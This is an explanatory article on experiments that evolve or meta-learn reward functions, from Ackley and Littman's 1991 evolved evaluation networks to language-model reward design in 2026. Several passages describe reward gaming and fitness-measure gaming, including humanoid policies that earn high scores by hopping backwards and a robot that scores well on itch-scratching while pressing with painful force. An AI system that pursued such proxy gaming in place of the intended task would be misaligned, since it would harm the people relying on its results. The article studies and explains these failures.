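# Experiments that evolve or meta-learn reward functions, and the gaming they reveal

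## Two levels of learning: a fitness measure that selects reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to maximize a numerical reward. A person usually writes the reward function, the rule that turns what happens into that number. In a smaller number of experiments, a second process searches for the reward function instead. It lets agents learn under many candidate functions and keeps those whose agents do best on a separate score called the fitness measure. Early examples, from 1991, come from artificial life, where simulated creatures inherited their sense of what was good for them. In the newest ones, from 2026, language models write and revise the reward function as code.

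Researchers have long known that a learner can raise its reward in ways nobody wanted. A search over reward functions also optimizes a fitness measure, so both the reward and the fitness measure can diverge from what the experimenters intended.

### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The agent acts in an environment one time step at a time. At each step it perceives a *state* (say, its position on a grid and whether it is hungry), picks an *action*, and receives a reward, which may be positive, negative or zero. Its *policy* is the mapping from states to actions. Learning changes the policy so as to raise the *return*, the sum of future rewards, in which most algorithms count later rewards for less:

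G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.99, a common choice, a reward that arrives a hundred steps later counts about 37% as much as the same reward received now.

For a distant reward to influence the present action, the agent needs an estimate of what each action leads to. Q-learning, the algorithm in several of the early experiments, keeps a table of such estimates, with one entry Q(s, a) for the return the agent expects after taking action a in state s. After every step it changes one entry:

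Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ maxᵦ Q(s′, b)]

Here s′ is the state that followed and b runs over the actions available there. The old estimate moves a fraction α of the way towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action. A formula like this, which determines how the agent changes after experience, is called an *update rule*. Over many visits, value spreads backwards from the food to the square beside it, and then down the corridor that leads there. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but with a small probability ε it takes a random one.

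An agent learns its values during its life, as predictions of reward, but the reward function itself comes from outside the learning update. Barto, Singh and Lewis point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that most algorithms assume almost nothing about the reward function, except perhaps that its output is bounded. Any process can therefore supply the reward, which leaves a very large space of reward functions to search.

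### Reward and fitness in an animal

A video game provides a score, and an engineer training a self-driving car can specify rewards and penalties by hand, but animals receive no reward signal from outside. In *Where does value come from?*, Juechems and Summerfield call this the "reward paradox": the taste of an apple is just another sensory observation, which the animal's own nervous system must turn into a reward.

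For an animal that likes sweet things, sweetness is a reward. The animal receives it from moment to moment, and it shapes what the animal learns to look for within its lifetime. The animal's fitness is the number of offspring it leaves. Natural selection acts on fitness over generations, but the animal never receives fitness as a signal. As long as most sweet things in the habitat are ripe fruit, an animal that learns to find sweetness also feeds itself and breeds.

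The two quantities differ even in healthy animals in ordinary surroundings. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Lewis and colleagues cite examples from psychology. Animals eat palatable food that meets no apparent bodily need, and hungry rats will, under certain conditions, explore an unfamiliar space before they eat. Their explanation is that exploring helped animals reproduce over many generations, so evolution made it rewarding in itself.

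Researchers often call a reward *intrinsic* if the agent's built-in or learned function produces it, and *extrinsic* if it is the task's score. The distinction is not sharp. Barto and colleagues argue that every reward signal arises inside the animal, and that rewards differ only in how directly the rewarded behaviour affects reproductive success.

### The two loops in symbols

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned this picture into a search problem. The experimenter fixes four things: an agent A, a space R of reward functions that A could use, a distribution P over environments, and a fitness measure F. Now give the agent some reward function r from R, draw an environment E from P, and let the agent live out its lifetime there. The result is a history h, the record of everything it perceived and did. F turns that whole history into one number. The best reward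 function is

r* = arg max over r in R of 𝔼[F(h)], with E ~ P and h ~ ⟨A(r), E⟩

The angle brackets stand for agent A acting in environment E with reward function r. 𝔼 is the average over environments and over the chance events of each lifetime. In practice, the experimenter estimates it by running N lifetimes, each with a newly sampled environment and a reset agent, computing F(h) for each, and taking the mean.

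The agent's learning during one lifetime is the *inner loop*, and the search over r is the *outer loop*. The outer loop passes r to the inner loop and gets back only F(h), and the agent does not need to observe F. The discount factor applies only in the inner loop, so an agent may give less weight to meals a hundred steps away, while F counts every meal in the lifetime equally.

The two loops should pick up different regularities. In one of the grid worlds that Singh and colleagues built, food is in one corner and water in another, and their locations change between environments but stay fixed during a life. Drinking helps in every environment, so the reward function can encode that, but the agent has to learn where the water is each time. The formula also implies that r* depends on the particular learner and on P. A reward that works well for one agent may do little for another that plans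 differently or lives longer.

### Why search for a reward when the fitness measure is known

The agent could instead be rewarded for F directly. Singh and colleagues define a *fitness-based reward* as one that adds up to F over a lifetime, for instance 1 at the birth of each child and 0 at all other times. If R contains this reward, r* can't have lower expected fitness, because r* is the best member of R. Whether r* does better depends on the agent's limitations.

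Births and completed robot tasks are rare. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (2025) describes rewards for outcomes as objective but sparse. Sparse rewards make learning hard because the Q-learning formula has no reward to spread backwards until the first non-zero r arrives, and until then the agent wanders. Delay makes learning harder still, since a birth comes long after the meals that made it possible and the learner has to work out which of thousands of actions led to it. Luck adds noise, because even a good forager may leave no young in a bad year.

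Singh and colleagues concede that an agent with unlimited time, an unchanging world and a sound learning algorithm could manage with the fitness-based reward alone. But F covers the agent's whole life, including the time it spends learning, so learning speed matters as well as the final policy. They quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue similarly that a creature that fully understood the causal structure of its world would do best to value only descendants, while one without this understanding gains from valuing intermediate things like eating.

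The outer loop can use a sparse and noisy F because it needs only one number per lifetime and can average over many lifetimes. This takes a lot of computation, and one grid-world search by the same group scored 54,000 reward functions.

### What does the searching, and what it can change

*Evolution* keeps a population of candidate reward functions, discards those whose agents score badly, and replaces them with mutated or recombined copies of the rest. It needs only a fitness score for each agent, so it can vary almost anything, including the weights of an inherited *evaluation network* (a neural network that rates how good a situation is based on the agent's perceptions), the points an agent gets for various events in a game, or a small program.

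*Exhaustive search* divides the allowed values into steps and tries every combination. This works only for short tables. In the food-and-water world, Singh and colleagues assigned one reward to each of the four combinations of hungry or not and thirsty or not, which gave 3,240 tables to test.

A *meta-gradient* is the derivative of a trained agent's performance with respect to the parameters of the reward or learning rule that guided its training. The outer loop uses it to find which small change to r would have made the trained agent better. *Gradient Ascent Critic Optimization* (Dabney and Barto, 2010) explored an early related method, which computes the gradient of fitness with respect to the reward function from a trajectory of experience. Such methods need smooth parameters, and often access to the inside of the agent's update. They can tune the numbers inside a reward network or an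 entire update rule. When they tune an update rule, the rule takes the place of r, and the outer loop selects how the agent learns.

*Language models* write the reward as code. The model gets a task description, often with the environment's source code, and proposes a program. Agents train on it, and the model revises the program based on the results. *R^2E* (2026) summarises the cycle as reward generation, training and reflection.

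These options trade flexibility against the number of evaluations needed. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of language-model methods by researchers at Edinburgh and Anthropic, notes that the older searches over programs needed many evaluations, while more structured methods needed a fixed family of rewards or access to the agent's optimisation. A language model draws on programming knowledge for each guess, so it can work with far fewer evaluations. One full-budget search in that comparison used 40 training runs.

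### Gaming the reward and gaming the fitness measure

In a hypothetical example, a simulated forager's fitness is its number of offspring. Evolution has given it a reward of 1 for each sweet mouthful, in worlds where only ripe fruit is sweet. It then enters a world that also has a tree whose sap is sweet but contains no energy. Its learning still works properly. Its value estimates rise near the tree, so it settles there and collects more reward, but it leaves no offspring. An agent is *gaming the reward* when it raises its reward while its fitness falls or stays flat.

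Mild versions occur in real searches. Some of the 3,240 tables in the food-and-water world rewarded freedom from thirst so heavily that the agents stayed hydrated but did not eat often enough. Because F counted only eating, those tables scored badly and the search did not select them.

*Gaming the fitness measure* happens one level up, when the outer loop finds a reward function that scores well on F without producing the behavior the experimenters wanted. Suppose they want skilled foragers and measure fitness by lifespan. In their simulator, moving uses energy but, by an oversight, standing still uses none. The outer loop finds a reward function that rewards standing still, so the agents learn to do that and all survive to the time limit. Reward and fitness are both high, so comparing them would not reveal the problem.

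*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes a measure with this weakness. Its agents trained on rewards written by language models, and the benchmark's own hand-made reward served as the yardstick. On tasks that asked a simulated humanoid to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 learned policies earned more than 75% of the yardstick score, and human raters judged all 9 unnatural. To test whether the learning algorithms were to blame, the researchers wrote two policies by hand. These earned comparable scores by hopping backwards or rocking in place, so the fault lies in the yardstick. The rating study was small, and two of the authors did the rating, but the hand-written policies' scores do not depend on anyone's judgment of gaits. In another task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch even though it pressed on the arm at one point with more than 3,000 newtons, enough to cause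 severe pain.

Low fitness alone is not evidence of gaming. Singh and colleagues let an agent hunt worms on a small grid for 10,000 steps under a fitness-based reward of 1 for each worm eaten. It ate about 1.1 worms on average, while an agent that moved at random ate about 60.5. An agent with the best reward the search found, which also rewarded actions the agent had not taken recently, ate 408.7. The agent with the fitness-based reward could not have gamed it, because its reward and its fitness were the same number. It got stuck because it could not see worms from a distance and its learned model of the world placed food where it had eaten before, and the reward did not help it overcome these limits.

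One could also call this a failure of learning, since the agent did not find existing policies with far more reward. The two descriptions overlap, but the two-loop scheme holds A fixed and searches for the r that suits it, so it attributes the loss to the reward function. A good reward function can therefore look bad when the cause is a badly chosen step size or too little exploration. Singh and colleagues guarded against this in their Q-learning experiments by running each reward function at a range of settings for α and ε and keeping its best result.

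### Three questions for each experiment

Researchers can read a reward table with four entries directly, but they have to infer a reward encoded in a network's weights from what the agent comes to seek or avoid. In both cases, the main interest is how far the resulting reward departs from the fitness measure F.

The outer loop selects r for its average performance over P with one kind of learner, so new environments drawn from P are only a mild test of how well r generalises. Changing the world's rules, lengthening lifetimes or using a different learning algorithm makes the test harder. The sweet sap example shows that a reward can pass the mild test and fail a harder one.

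To catch an agent gaming its reward, an experimenter has to record reward and fitness separately. Catching a search that games the fitness measure takes a further check on behaviour, such as having people watch recordings, which has its own weaknesses. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, human ratings of task completion correlated with benchmark scores at 0.78 on a set of robot-arm tasks but at only 0.26 on the humanoid tasks, partly because viewers find it hard to judge forward speed in a poor gait. Many experiments report only a fitness curve, which can rise either because the agents are getting better at the task or because the search is exploiting a flaw in the measure.

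## Ackley and Littman's evolved evaluation networks, from 1991 to the 2026 re-implementation

David Ackley and Michael Littman, of the telephone-company laboratory Bellcore, ran an early and influential experiment in a simulated world whose creatures ate, fled from predators, bred and died. Each creature inherited a small neural network that rated its situation, and during its life it learned from changes in that rating. Ackley and Littman called this Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning (ERL). Their paper, *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution* (1992), belongs to a conference held in 1990, and later authors often date it 1991. The paper explains that birth and death rates result from what each organism decides to do, rather than being inputs to the simulation. Fitness is therefore just the number of offspring a creature leaves, and the program needs no formula to calculate it.

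The original paper gives few numbers. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo (2026) rebuilt its world as open-source code and published their settings in *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*. They kept as close to the original as they could but had to choose many of the values themselves.

### The world and its inhabitants

In the rebuilt version, the world is a grid of 100 by 100 squares, with walls around the edge and at random places inside. Plants sprout at random. An agent has energy (at most 100) and health (at most 1), and it dies when either reaches zero. Each move uses 0.3 units of energy, so a full supply lasts about 333 moves. A plant restores energy to full, and a corpse gives 50 units. Each collision with a wall or attack by a carnivore reduces health by 0.1, so ten of them kill an agent at full health.

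Carnivores see six squares ahead and agents only four, so a carnivore can start chasing an agent before the agent can see it. An agent that climbs a tree becomes invisible to carnivores, but it can't move again until it climbs down.

In the original, an agent with enough stored energy either clones itself with mutations or mates with a nearby agent, according to *GAs in Scientific Models*, a set of lecture notes from Montana State University. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo set the threshold for reproducing at 60 units of energy. Producing a child uses 50 units, which an agent can get by eating a single plant.

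An agent receives 28 numbers as input. Six come from each of the four compass directions, one for each kind of thing the agent can see: an empty square, a wall, a plant, a tree, a carnivore or another agent. The number is 1 if the thing is on the next square, falls in equal steps to 0.5 at a distance of four squares, and is 0 beyond that. The remaining four inputs are the agent's health, its energy, a signal that it is in a tree, and a constant 1.

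### What the genome contains and how an agent learns

The genome holds the weights of two networks. The *action network* turns the 28 inputs into two output bits, which together encode a move north, east, south or west. The genome sets only its starting weights, and learning changes them throughout the agent's life. The *evaluation network* turns the same 28 inputs into a single number representing how good the situation is. Its weights stay fixed from birth to death. Both networks have a single layer, so in the rebuilt version an agent inherits 56 action weights and 28 evaluation weights.

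The reward is the change in evaluation from one step to the next:

r = E(now) − E(one step ago)

Suppose an agent sees a plant three squares to the north. Its input for "plant, north" is about 0.67, and its evaluation network outputs 0.4. The agent steps north, the input rises to 0.83, and the evaluation rises to 0.6. The reward for the step is the change in evaluation, 0.6 − 0.4 = +0.2. (A weight of about 4.9 on this one input would produce that change, if the network passes its weighted sum through the usual S-shaped function.)

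The action network now has to become more likely to choose north in that situation. In the 2026 version its weights θ change by

Δθ = α · sign(r) · ∇ ln π(a | x)

Here π(a | x) is the probability that the network picks action a when it perceives x, and the gradient ∇ ln π points in the direction that makes this action more probable. The learning rate α is 0.05. Only the sign of the reward enters the formula, so a rise of 0.2 in the evaluation produces the same update as a rise of 0.01, and a fall pushes the weights the other way. If the agent had a 30% chance of producing one of the two bits that encode north, a single update after a rise increases this to about 31%, counting only the plant input and the constant.

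One percentage point is a small change, so the agent also rehearses. After a reward, it repeats the update up to 20 times, stopping once a new random draw from its action network reproduces the successful move. After a punishment, it repeats the update until a draw produces a different move. The original agents also rehearsed this way.

The learning rule comes from an algorithm called complementary reinforcement back-propagation, which *Generalization and Scaling in Reinforcement Learning* had described shortly before. *CRBP*, an entry in a survey of reinforcement learning, classifies it as a method for immediate reward. An ERL agent looks only one step ahead, so its evaluation network has to rate situations higher the closer the agent is to food. If the network responded only to plants on the next square, an agent three squares away would get no guidance. In Q-learning, by contrast, value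 spreads backwards from the food over many visits. The inherited network thus serves as both the source of reward and the estimate of what lies ahead, which Q-learning keeps separate.

### What follows from rewarding a difference and keeping only its sign

Rewarding differences between evaluations prevents two obvious ways of gaming the reward. The raw rewards of a lifetime add up to the last evaluation minus the first, so an agent gains nothing on balance by pacing back and forth in front of a plant. An agent that sits still in a highly rated place gets no reward after it arrives.

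Keeping only the sign of the reward partly reopens the loophole. If an agent makes three small improvements and then one large drop back to its starting point, the raw rewards sum to zero, but the agent receives three positive signals and one negative. This matters less for an ERL agent than for a learner that adds up future rewards, because an ERL agent learns from each step separately and does not look for loops that yield net positive reward.

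When nothing is in view, the only input that changes from step to step is the agent's energy, which drops slightly with each move. If the evaluation network gives energy a positive weight, as seems sensible, every uneventful move lowers the evaluation slightly. The formula punishes that move at full strength because it uses only the sign of the change. A network with a *negative* weight on energy would instead reinforce whatever the agent was doing, and so keep it walking in a straight line. That could help, since the agent would cover more ground than one that keeps changing direction. The behavior that the 28 inherited weights teach therefore depends partly on the update rule.

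When an agent breeds, it passes on the weights it was born with (mutated, and mixed with a partner's if it mates), but nothing it has learned. Lamarckian inheritance, in which offspring inherit acquired traits, is easy to program, and Ackley and Littman tried it in a separate project with about a million simulated individuals. According to Kevin Kelly's *Out of Control*, it found solutions almost twice as good on the harder problems. The ERL world is strictly Darwinian, so learning can affect the genes only by changing which agents live long enough to breed.

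### The original comparison

Ackley and Littman compared five kinds of population: one that both learned and evolved, one that only learned, one that only evolved, and two controls, one with agents that had fixed random weights and one with agents that moved at random. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo report that the populations with both learning and evolution lasted significantly longer than the rest, and that learning alone did better than evolution alone. Ackley and Littman took the comparison as support for their hypothesis that evolution and learning can aid each other.

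The paper gave no variance estimates, confidence intervals or formal tests, so the comparison gives a ranking but no measure of its reliability. The ranking does have a plausible explanation. Nolfi and Floreano (1999), in *Learning and Evolution*, point out that evolution gets only one number from each life, while an individual receives sensory information at every moment. Most of that information doesn't directly indicate how well the individual is doing, but an inherited evaluation network can convert it into a signal that does. Nolfi and Floreano cite Ackley and Littman's work as an example.

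### How the Baldwin effect kept one population going

Ackley and Littman also recount the long history of one successful population to explain why it lasted so long and why it eventually died out. They attribute its longevity partly to the *Baldwin effect* and its extinction partly to a process they named *shielding*. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo say these interactions appear at very long horizons, giving more than three million time steps as an example.

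The psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed the Baldwin effect in 1896. *Meta-Learning by the Baldwin Effect* (2018) quotes Turney's description of its two parts. First, learning can speed up evolution. Second, because learning has drawbacks, a stable environment then favours individuals that do the right thing by instinct.

Hinton and Nowlan's model in *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (1987) shows how the first half works. A creature's brain has 20 possible connections, and only one arrangement of them brings any benefit. If genes fixed every connection, a blind search would have to find one arrangement among 2²⁰, or about a million. Hinton and Nowlan therefore allowed each gene a third value, "open", and let the creature guess the settings of its open connections up to 1,000 times in its life. A creature with ten correct genes and ten open ones has a 1 in 1,024 chance on each guess,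 and about a 62% chance of succeeding before it dies. With fifteen correct and five open, it needs about 32 guesses on average and enjoys the benefit for nearly its whole life. In the starting population, half the genes are open and the rest are split evenly between right and wrong, so about one genome in 315 has no wrong genes. Selection can start from those few and favour the ones with more correct genes, whereas without learning almost every genome would score the same.

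The second half follows from the disadvantages of learning. Nolfi and Floreano point out that a learner behaves badly until it has learned, may learn the wrong thing if it misses some vital experience, and can injure itself in the meantime. An individual born with the right behaviour avoids all of this.

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo illustrate the effect in the ERL world with plants. Early agents had to learn that plants were worth approaching. Because the reward came from the evaluation network, they could learn this only if they had inherited an evaluation that favoured plants. Agents born with a slight tendency to walk towards plants would have needed less learning and had more energy left for breeding. Over many generations, selection built the behaviour into the starting weights of the action network, and agents approached plants without having to learn it. Learning made some genes more useful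 than they would otherwise have been, but no acquired trait passed into the genes.

Assimilation of this kind does not always happen. Nolfi and Floreano report an analysis by Mayley, who found that it increases the more learning handicaps the learner and the more closely the changes made by learning match those that mutation can make. ERL seems to favour assimilation in the second respect, because learning and mutation both act on the weights of the action network. The same was true in an experiment by Nolfi and colleagues, but the learned traits did not become fully innate. Their simulated animals searched for food on a grid while learning to predict what they would sense next. Selection depended only on the food they ate, and the best 20 of 100 each left five mutated copies. Their descendants kept relying on learning, which had become so fast that it was only a small handicap. Mutation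 made random changes to a few weights, while learning changed many in a coordinated way, so mutation might have taken a very long time to reach a state that learning could reach quickly.

*Evolution, Learning, and Instinct* adds the condition that the instinct must raise fitness more reliably than the learned behaviour does, so learning can keep its advantage in a rapidly changing environment. In the ERL world plants are always food, so a taste for them is a good candidate for instinct. Moving away from the nearest carnivore is another, because the rule stays the same even though the carnivore's position keeps changing.

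### Shielding and the extinction

Once agents approach plants by instinct, they no longer need an evaluation network that teaches them to. In Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo's summary, shielding occurs when a well-adapted, hard-wired action network insulates a maladapted learning network from selection pressure. (The reverse case, in which learned behaviour covers up inherited weaknesses, goes by the name of the hiding effect in later work on mating.)

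In an early generation, a mutation that made an agent judge plants as bad instead of good would be fatal, because the agent would learn to avoid its food. In a later generation, the agent would be born with a strong habit of eating plants. Each meal would then act as a small punishment and weaken the habit a little, but the agent might have several children before it learned to stop eating plants. The children would inherit both the faulty judgement and the habit at its original strength, because agents don't pass on what they learn.

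Faults of this kind can build up quickly. The 2026 version uses a mutation rate of 0.05. If this means that each weight has a 5% chance of mutating at each birth, and selection does not correct the changes, half of the evaluation network's 28 weights will have changed within 14 generations. A population with excellent instincts could therefore lose its sense of what is good for it in a small fraction of the case study's duration.

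According to the paper, shielding contributed to the extinction, and the mechanism suggests two ways this could happen. A mutation might damage the instinct, and learning would no longer repair it as it did for the early agents. Or an agent might live long enough for its bad evaluations to weaken a good instinct. In both cases, the agents best protected by their instincts would mask the problem until it was widespread.

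Nolfi later showed that an untested learning process can do significant harm to well-adapted behaviour. When he switched on the prediction learning in lineages of the food-seeking animals that had evolved without any learning, they became significantly worse at finding food. The same learning made animals better at finding food if their lineages had evolved with it. Nolfi and Floreano attribute this difference to selection, which favours starting weights from which learning happens to lead in a useful direction. Shielding would remove this selection, because the outcome of learning would no longer affect which animals breed.

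All this fits Ackley and Littman's account, but they describe a single population, which they chose because it had been successful. Any finite population with random births and deaths will eventually die out, if only by chance. From one history, we can't tell whether the population died out because it gradually lost good judgement or because a bad season brought too many carnivores. Rerunning the last stretch with early evaluation networks in place of the late ones would separate the two explanations.

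### Whether shielding counts as gaming

At first a shielded agent has high fitness despite low reward, which is the opposite of gaming its reward. It eats plants by instinct and goes on to have children, even though its evaluation drops at every meal.

If learning then overcomes the instinct, the agent avoids plants and starves while its evaluations rise. This is gaming, as with the forager drawn to sweet but worthless sap. The forager's reward function, however, suited the world in which it evolved and became wrong only when that world changed. Under shielding, the reward function can decay even if the world stays the same, because selection has stopped maintaining it.

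Shielding is therefore a failure of the outer loop, and gaming may follow from it later. The two also require different tests. A new environment exposes a reward function like the forager's, but a shielded population could pass that test on instinct alone. To expose a decayed evaluation network, one would have to reset the action network to random weights and see what the agent learns to do. The same precaution applies to any search that evolves the starting policy and the reward function together, because a high fitness score does not show which of them produced it.

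Selection here acts on actual births, which leaves little room for gaming the fitness measure. But the case study and the comparison measured the survival of the population, which can differ from success in producing births. *Out of Control* describes how Ackley edited the genes of some evolved creatures by hand so that they could use resources they had neglected. Their world appears to be the one in the paper; Ackley showed a video of it at the 1990 conference. The edited creatures did better as individuals than any before them, but their numbers were always lower than those of the naturally evolved populations, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. This anecdote comes without population figures, but it does show that a search that rewards individual success can produce something its designers would count as worse.

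### The re-implementation of January 2026

Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo tested whether agents with readable rules could match agents with neural networks. They ran 4,000 trials for each of eight kinds of agents, using the same 4,000 starting conditions for every kind. A trial ended when every agent had died or at step 2,000, whichever came first, so "survival" refers to the population and not to any one agent.

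| Agents | Mean survival in steps | Median | Trials with survivors at step 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule lists, learning and evolution | 1,277 | 1,124 | 902 |
| Rule lists, learning only | 1,149 | 980 | 551 |
| Neural, learning and evolution | 1,075 | 888 | 479 |
| Neural, learning only | 1,015 | 844 | 347 |
| Rule lists, evolution only | 1,013 | 891 | 254 |
| Neural, fixed weights | 905 | 799 | 133 |
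| Random movement | 864 | 766 | 132 |
| Neural, evolution only | 837 | 748 | 92 |

Among the neural agents, those that both learned and evolved came first and those that only learned came second, as in 1991. Surprisingly, those that only evolved came last and died out sooner than agents that moved at random. The paper does not explain this. One possibility is again that a high birth rate does not ensure the population's survival, because a lineage that breeds fast may also use up the food around it.

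Evolution shortened the survival of neural populations from 905 steps to 837 when the agents could not learn, and lengthened it from 1,015 to 1,075 when they could. This is better evidence for Ackley and Littman's hypothesis than the ranking alone, at least for the effect of learning on evolution.

### What the 61 steps say about the evolved judgements

The gap of 61 steps is statistically significant, since the published standard errors imply a 95% interval of roughly 40 to 81 steps. It is small, about 6% of the survival time, but for two reasons the experiment can't show that evolved evaluation networks are hardly better than arbitrary ones.

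The comparison changes two things at once, because agents with learning and evolution inherit both their evaluation network and the starting weights of their action network, while agents with only learning inherit neither. None of the eight conditions combines an inherited evaluation network with random starting action weights, so we can't tell how much each contributed to the 61 steps. Inherited action weights were a handicap without learning, but that doesn't establish that the evaluation network contributed more than 61 steps, because the effects interact too strongly to simply be added.

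The runs were also very short. The cap of 2,000 steps equals six full stores of energy, and the processes in the 1991 case study took more than a thousand times as long. According to *Out of Control*, successful individuals in Ackley's world lived for 25,000 steps, over twelve times the new study's cap, though steps in the two versions may not be equivalent. Selection had little time to improve judgements that began at random, and Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo leave the Baldwin effect and shielding to longer runs. The cap also compresses the differences, because a population that would have lasted 50,000 steps is recorded as lasting 2,000. Populations reached the cap in 12% of the trials with learning and evolution and in 9% of those with learning only.

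With learning alone, agents outlasted those with fixed weights by 109 steps, even though selection had not shaped their evaluation networks. This is puzzling, because arbitrary goals should do as much harm as good on average. Death may explain part of the benefit, because agents whose arbitrary judgements taught them to run into walls would soon die, and a population lasts as long as its last member. An agent with fixed weights, by contrast, cannot change a bad habit. Whatever the reason, much of the value of learning in these short runs did not depend on evolved judgements.

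### Agents with rules in place of networks

Each rule-list agent had two rules. A rule consists of a condition and a set of preferences among the moves, and it applies to the extent that its condition holds and the conditions of earlier rules do not. For example, the first rule might favor fleeing when a carnivore is near, and the second might favor approaching plants otherwise. Because conditions can hold partially, the agent can learn by the same gradient formula as the neural agents.

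With learning and evolution, these agents survived 202 steps longer than their neural counterparts. Without evolution, they still survived 74 steps longer than neural agents that had both. Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo conclude that the form of the policy can matter more than adding evolution. However, they also made the evaluation network a rule list, so the agents differed in their reward function as well as their policy. Two rules can rate plants as good unless a carnivore is close, which a single layer of weights can't express. Some of the advantage may come from these better judgements.

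Evolution added 128 steps for the rule-list learners, about twice as many as for the neural ones. The same two reservations apply to this figure.

### What the 1991 paper left unspecified

According to Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, the original paper reports few of its settings, omits the learning rates and a formal description of the networks' inputs, and came without code. Different settings could therefore explain either agreement or disagreement between the two studies. The new study also needs careful reading, because Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo say that ChatGPT wrote the first draft of every section, and the text does not always match the tables. At one point it places the neural agents that learn but do not evolve among the worst, although they rank fourth of eight.

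The new study reports survival times but not the evolved weights, so it does not show what the agents came to treat as good. It also does not compare the agents' evaluations with their survival or number of offspring. Without that comparison, the published results cannot show whether some agents may have raised their own evaluations as they starved. Because the code is open, anyone can record the weights and evaluations and run the populations for longer.

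## Simulated animals that learned from rewards unlike their fitness

The 2026 re-implementation of Ackley and Littman's world did not include agents that inherit an evaluation network but start life with random action weights. Batali and Grundy had already tested such agents in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (1996), using worlds so small that they could print an agent's evolved reward for every possible situation. Their agents' rewards differed from fitness in ways that often helped. In some later simulations the difference was harmful. Agents learned to avoid mating because it lowered their reward, and their population nearly died out.

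### Why one evaluator has to be innate

An animal that learns must be able to tell whether a change in its behaviour was an improvement. Batali and Grundy call the mechanism that judges this a *motivation system*. An animal might learn part of its motivation system too, but it would need another evaluator to guide that learning, and if that evaluator were also learned, it would need yet another. At least one evaluator must therefore be innate. This problem doesn't arise in Hinton and Nowlan's model of the Baldwin effect, because the experimenters determine when a creature has guessed correctly and can stop.

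The argument only requires the innate evaluator to be accurate enough to produce good behaviour, because selection acts on behaviour.

Ackley and Littman's creatures had an easy version of the task, because their evaluation networks received health and energy as inputs. Batali and Grundy removed this help. Each of their worlds has 16 numbered states and four actions. One rule determines which state follows each action, and another gives every state a fitness of −1, 0 or +1. An agent perceives only the four binary digits of the state's number, not its fitness.

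In the count-flip world, each action flips one binary digit, and fitness depends on how many digits are 1. In mod-inc, the actions add 0, 1, 2 or 3 to the state's number, and fitness depends on the remainder after dividing that number by three. In small-world, fitness repeats every four states, while the effects of the actions follow a cycle of three.

Batali and Grundy compared three designs of agent:

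- A *direct-choice* agent has a network that turns the state into an action, as in Ackley and Littman's world. The evaluator's output trains this network.
- A *reward-predicting* agent has a network that predicts, for each possible action, how highly the evaluator will rate the result. The agent usually takes the action with the highest prediction.
- A *world-modelling* agent predicts which state each action will produce, passes these predictions to its evaluator, and usually takes the action with the best rating.

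Each of the three designs had a learning and a non-learning version, for six architectures in total. Every population had 60 agents, and fitter agents left more mutated copies. A learner's score was averaged over its whole life, so clumsy early behaviour counted against it.

The table shows average fitness at generation 200 over ten runs. In each cell, the first figure is for agents that did not learn, and the second and third are for learners that met every state 100 and 500 times, respectively.

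| Design | Count-flip | Mod-inc | Small-world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct choice | 0.69 / 0.60 / 0.63 | 0.45 / 0.46 / 0.50 | 0.44 / 0.58 / 0.63 |
| Reward-predicting | 0.77 / 0.70 / 0.62 | 0.59 / 0.52 / 0.43 | 0.54 / 0.52 / 0.55 |
| World-modelling | 0.53 / 0.43 / 0.48 | 0.33 / 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.38 / 0.45 / 0.55 |

Comparing scores within a world is safest. The published rules of count-flip allow an average of at most 7/16 per action, so its figures must be on some other scale.

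### When an evolved evaluator was good enough to learn from

Learning reliably raised fitness only in small-world, and there only for two of the three designs. In the other two worlds, it made little difference or lowered fitness. In both of those worlds, reward-predicting agents that encountered each state 500 times scored well below their non-learning counterparts.

Batali and Grundy explain this by how well each problem divides into parts. Evolution can produce an evaluator that recognises good states, and the agent can then learn how to reach them. This helps if both parts are easier than finding the right action directly. To measure how hard it is to judge states, they calculated how sharply fitness differs between states with similar binary digits, which came to 0.42 for small-world and about 0.6 for the other two worlds. The outcomes of different actions were also more alike in small-world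 (0.76, against about 1). But choosing the right action was harder there than in count-flip, as measured by how much fitness varies among the states within reach (0.73 against 0.59). In count-flip, agents could therefore evolve good responses without an evaluator. Three worlds are too few to establish a general rule, and they call their generalisations provisional.

The accuracy of the evolved evaluators fits this explanation. Among direct-choice learners, the correlation between the evaluator's output and fitness levelled off near 0.25 in count-flip, reached 0.4 in mod-inc, and rose to just over 0.7 in small-world.

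Batali and Grundy then gave every newborn random action weights, so that it inherited only the evaluator. The direct-choice learners scored significantly lower than before, although their evaluators became about as accurate as before. So inherited habits had contributed a good part of the earlier scores. The scores of reward-predicting learners fell by even more, but their evaluators became more accurate than those of agents that inherited habits. This result would be expected under shielding, since selection acts more strongly on an evaluator when instinct can't substitute for it.

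### Errors that made the reward more useful

In small-world, states 0, 4, 8 and 12 have a fitness of +1, states 1, 5, 9 and 13 have −1, and the rest have 0. Batali and Grundy printed the state ratings from the evaluator of one direct-choice learner in generation 200. It rated the four good states close to 1 and the four bad ones much lower. Among the neutral states, it rated 2, 10 and 14 high and the other five low. Apart from state 6, it treated even-numbered states as good and odd-numbered ones as bad, which a network can do using only the last binary digit of the state's number. An evaluator with exactly this pattern has a correlation of 0.71 with fitness, about where the population average levelled off. A reward-predicting agent had evolved almost the same pattern.

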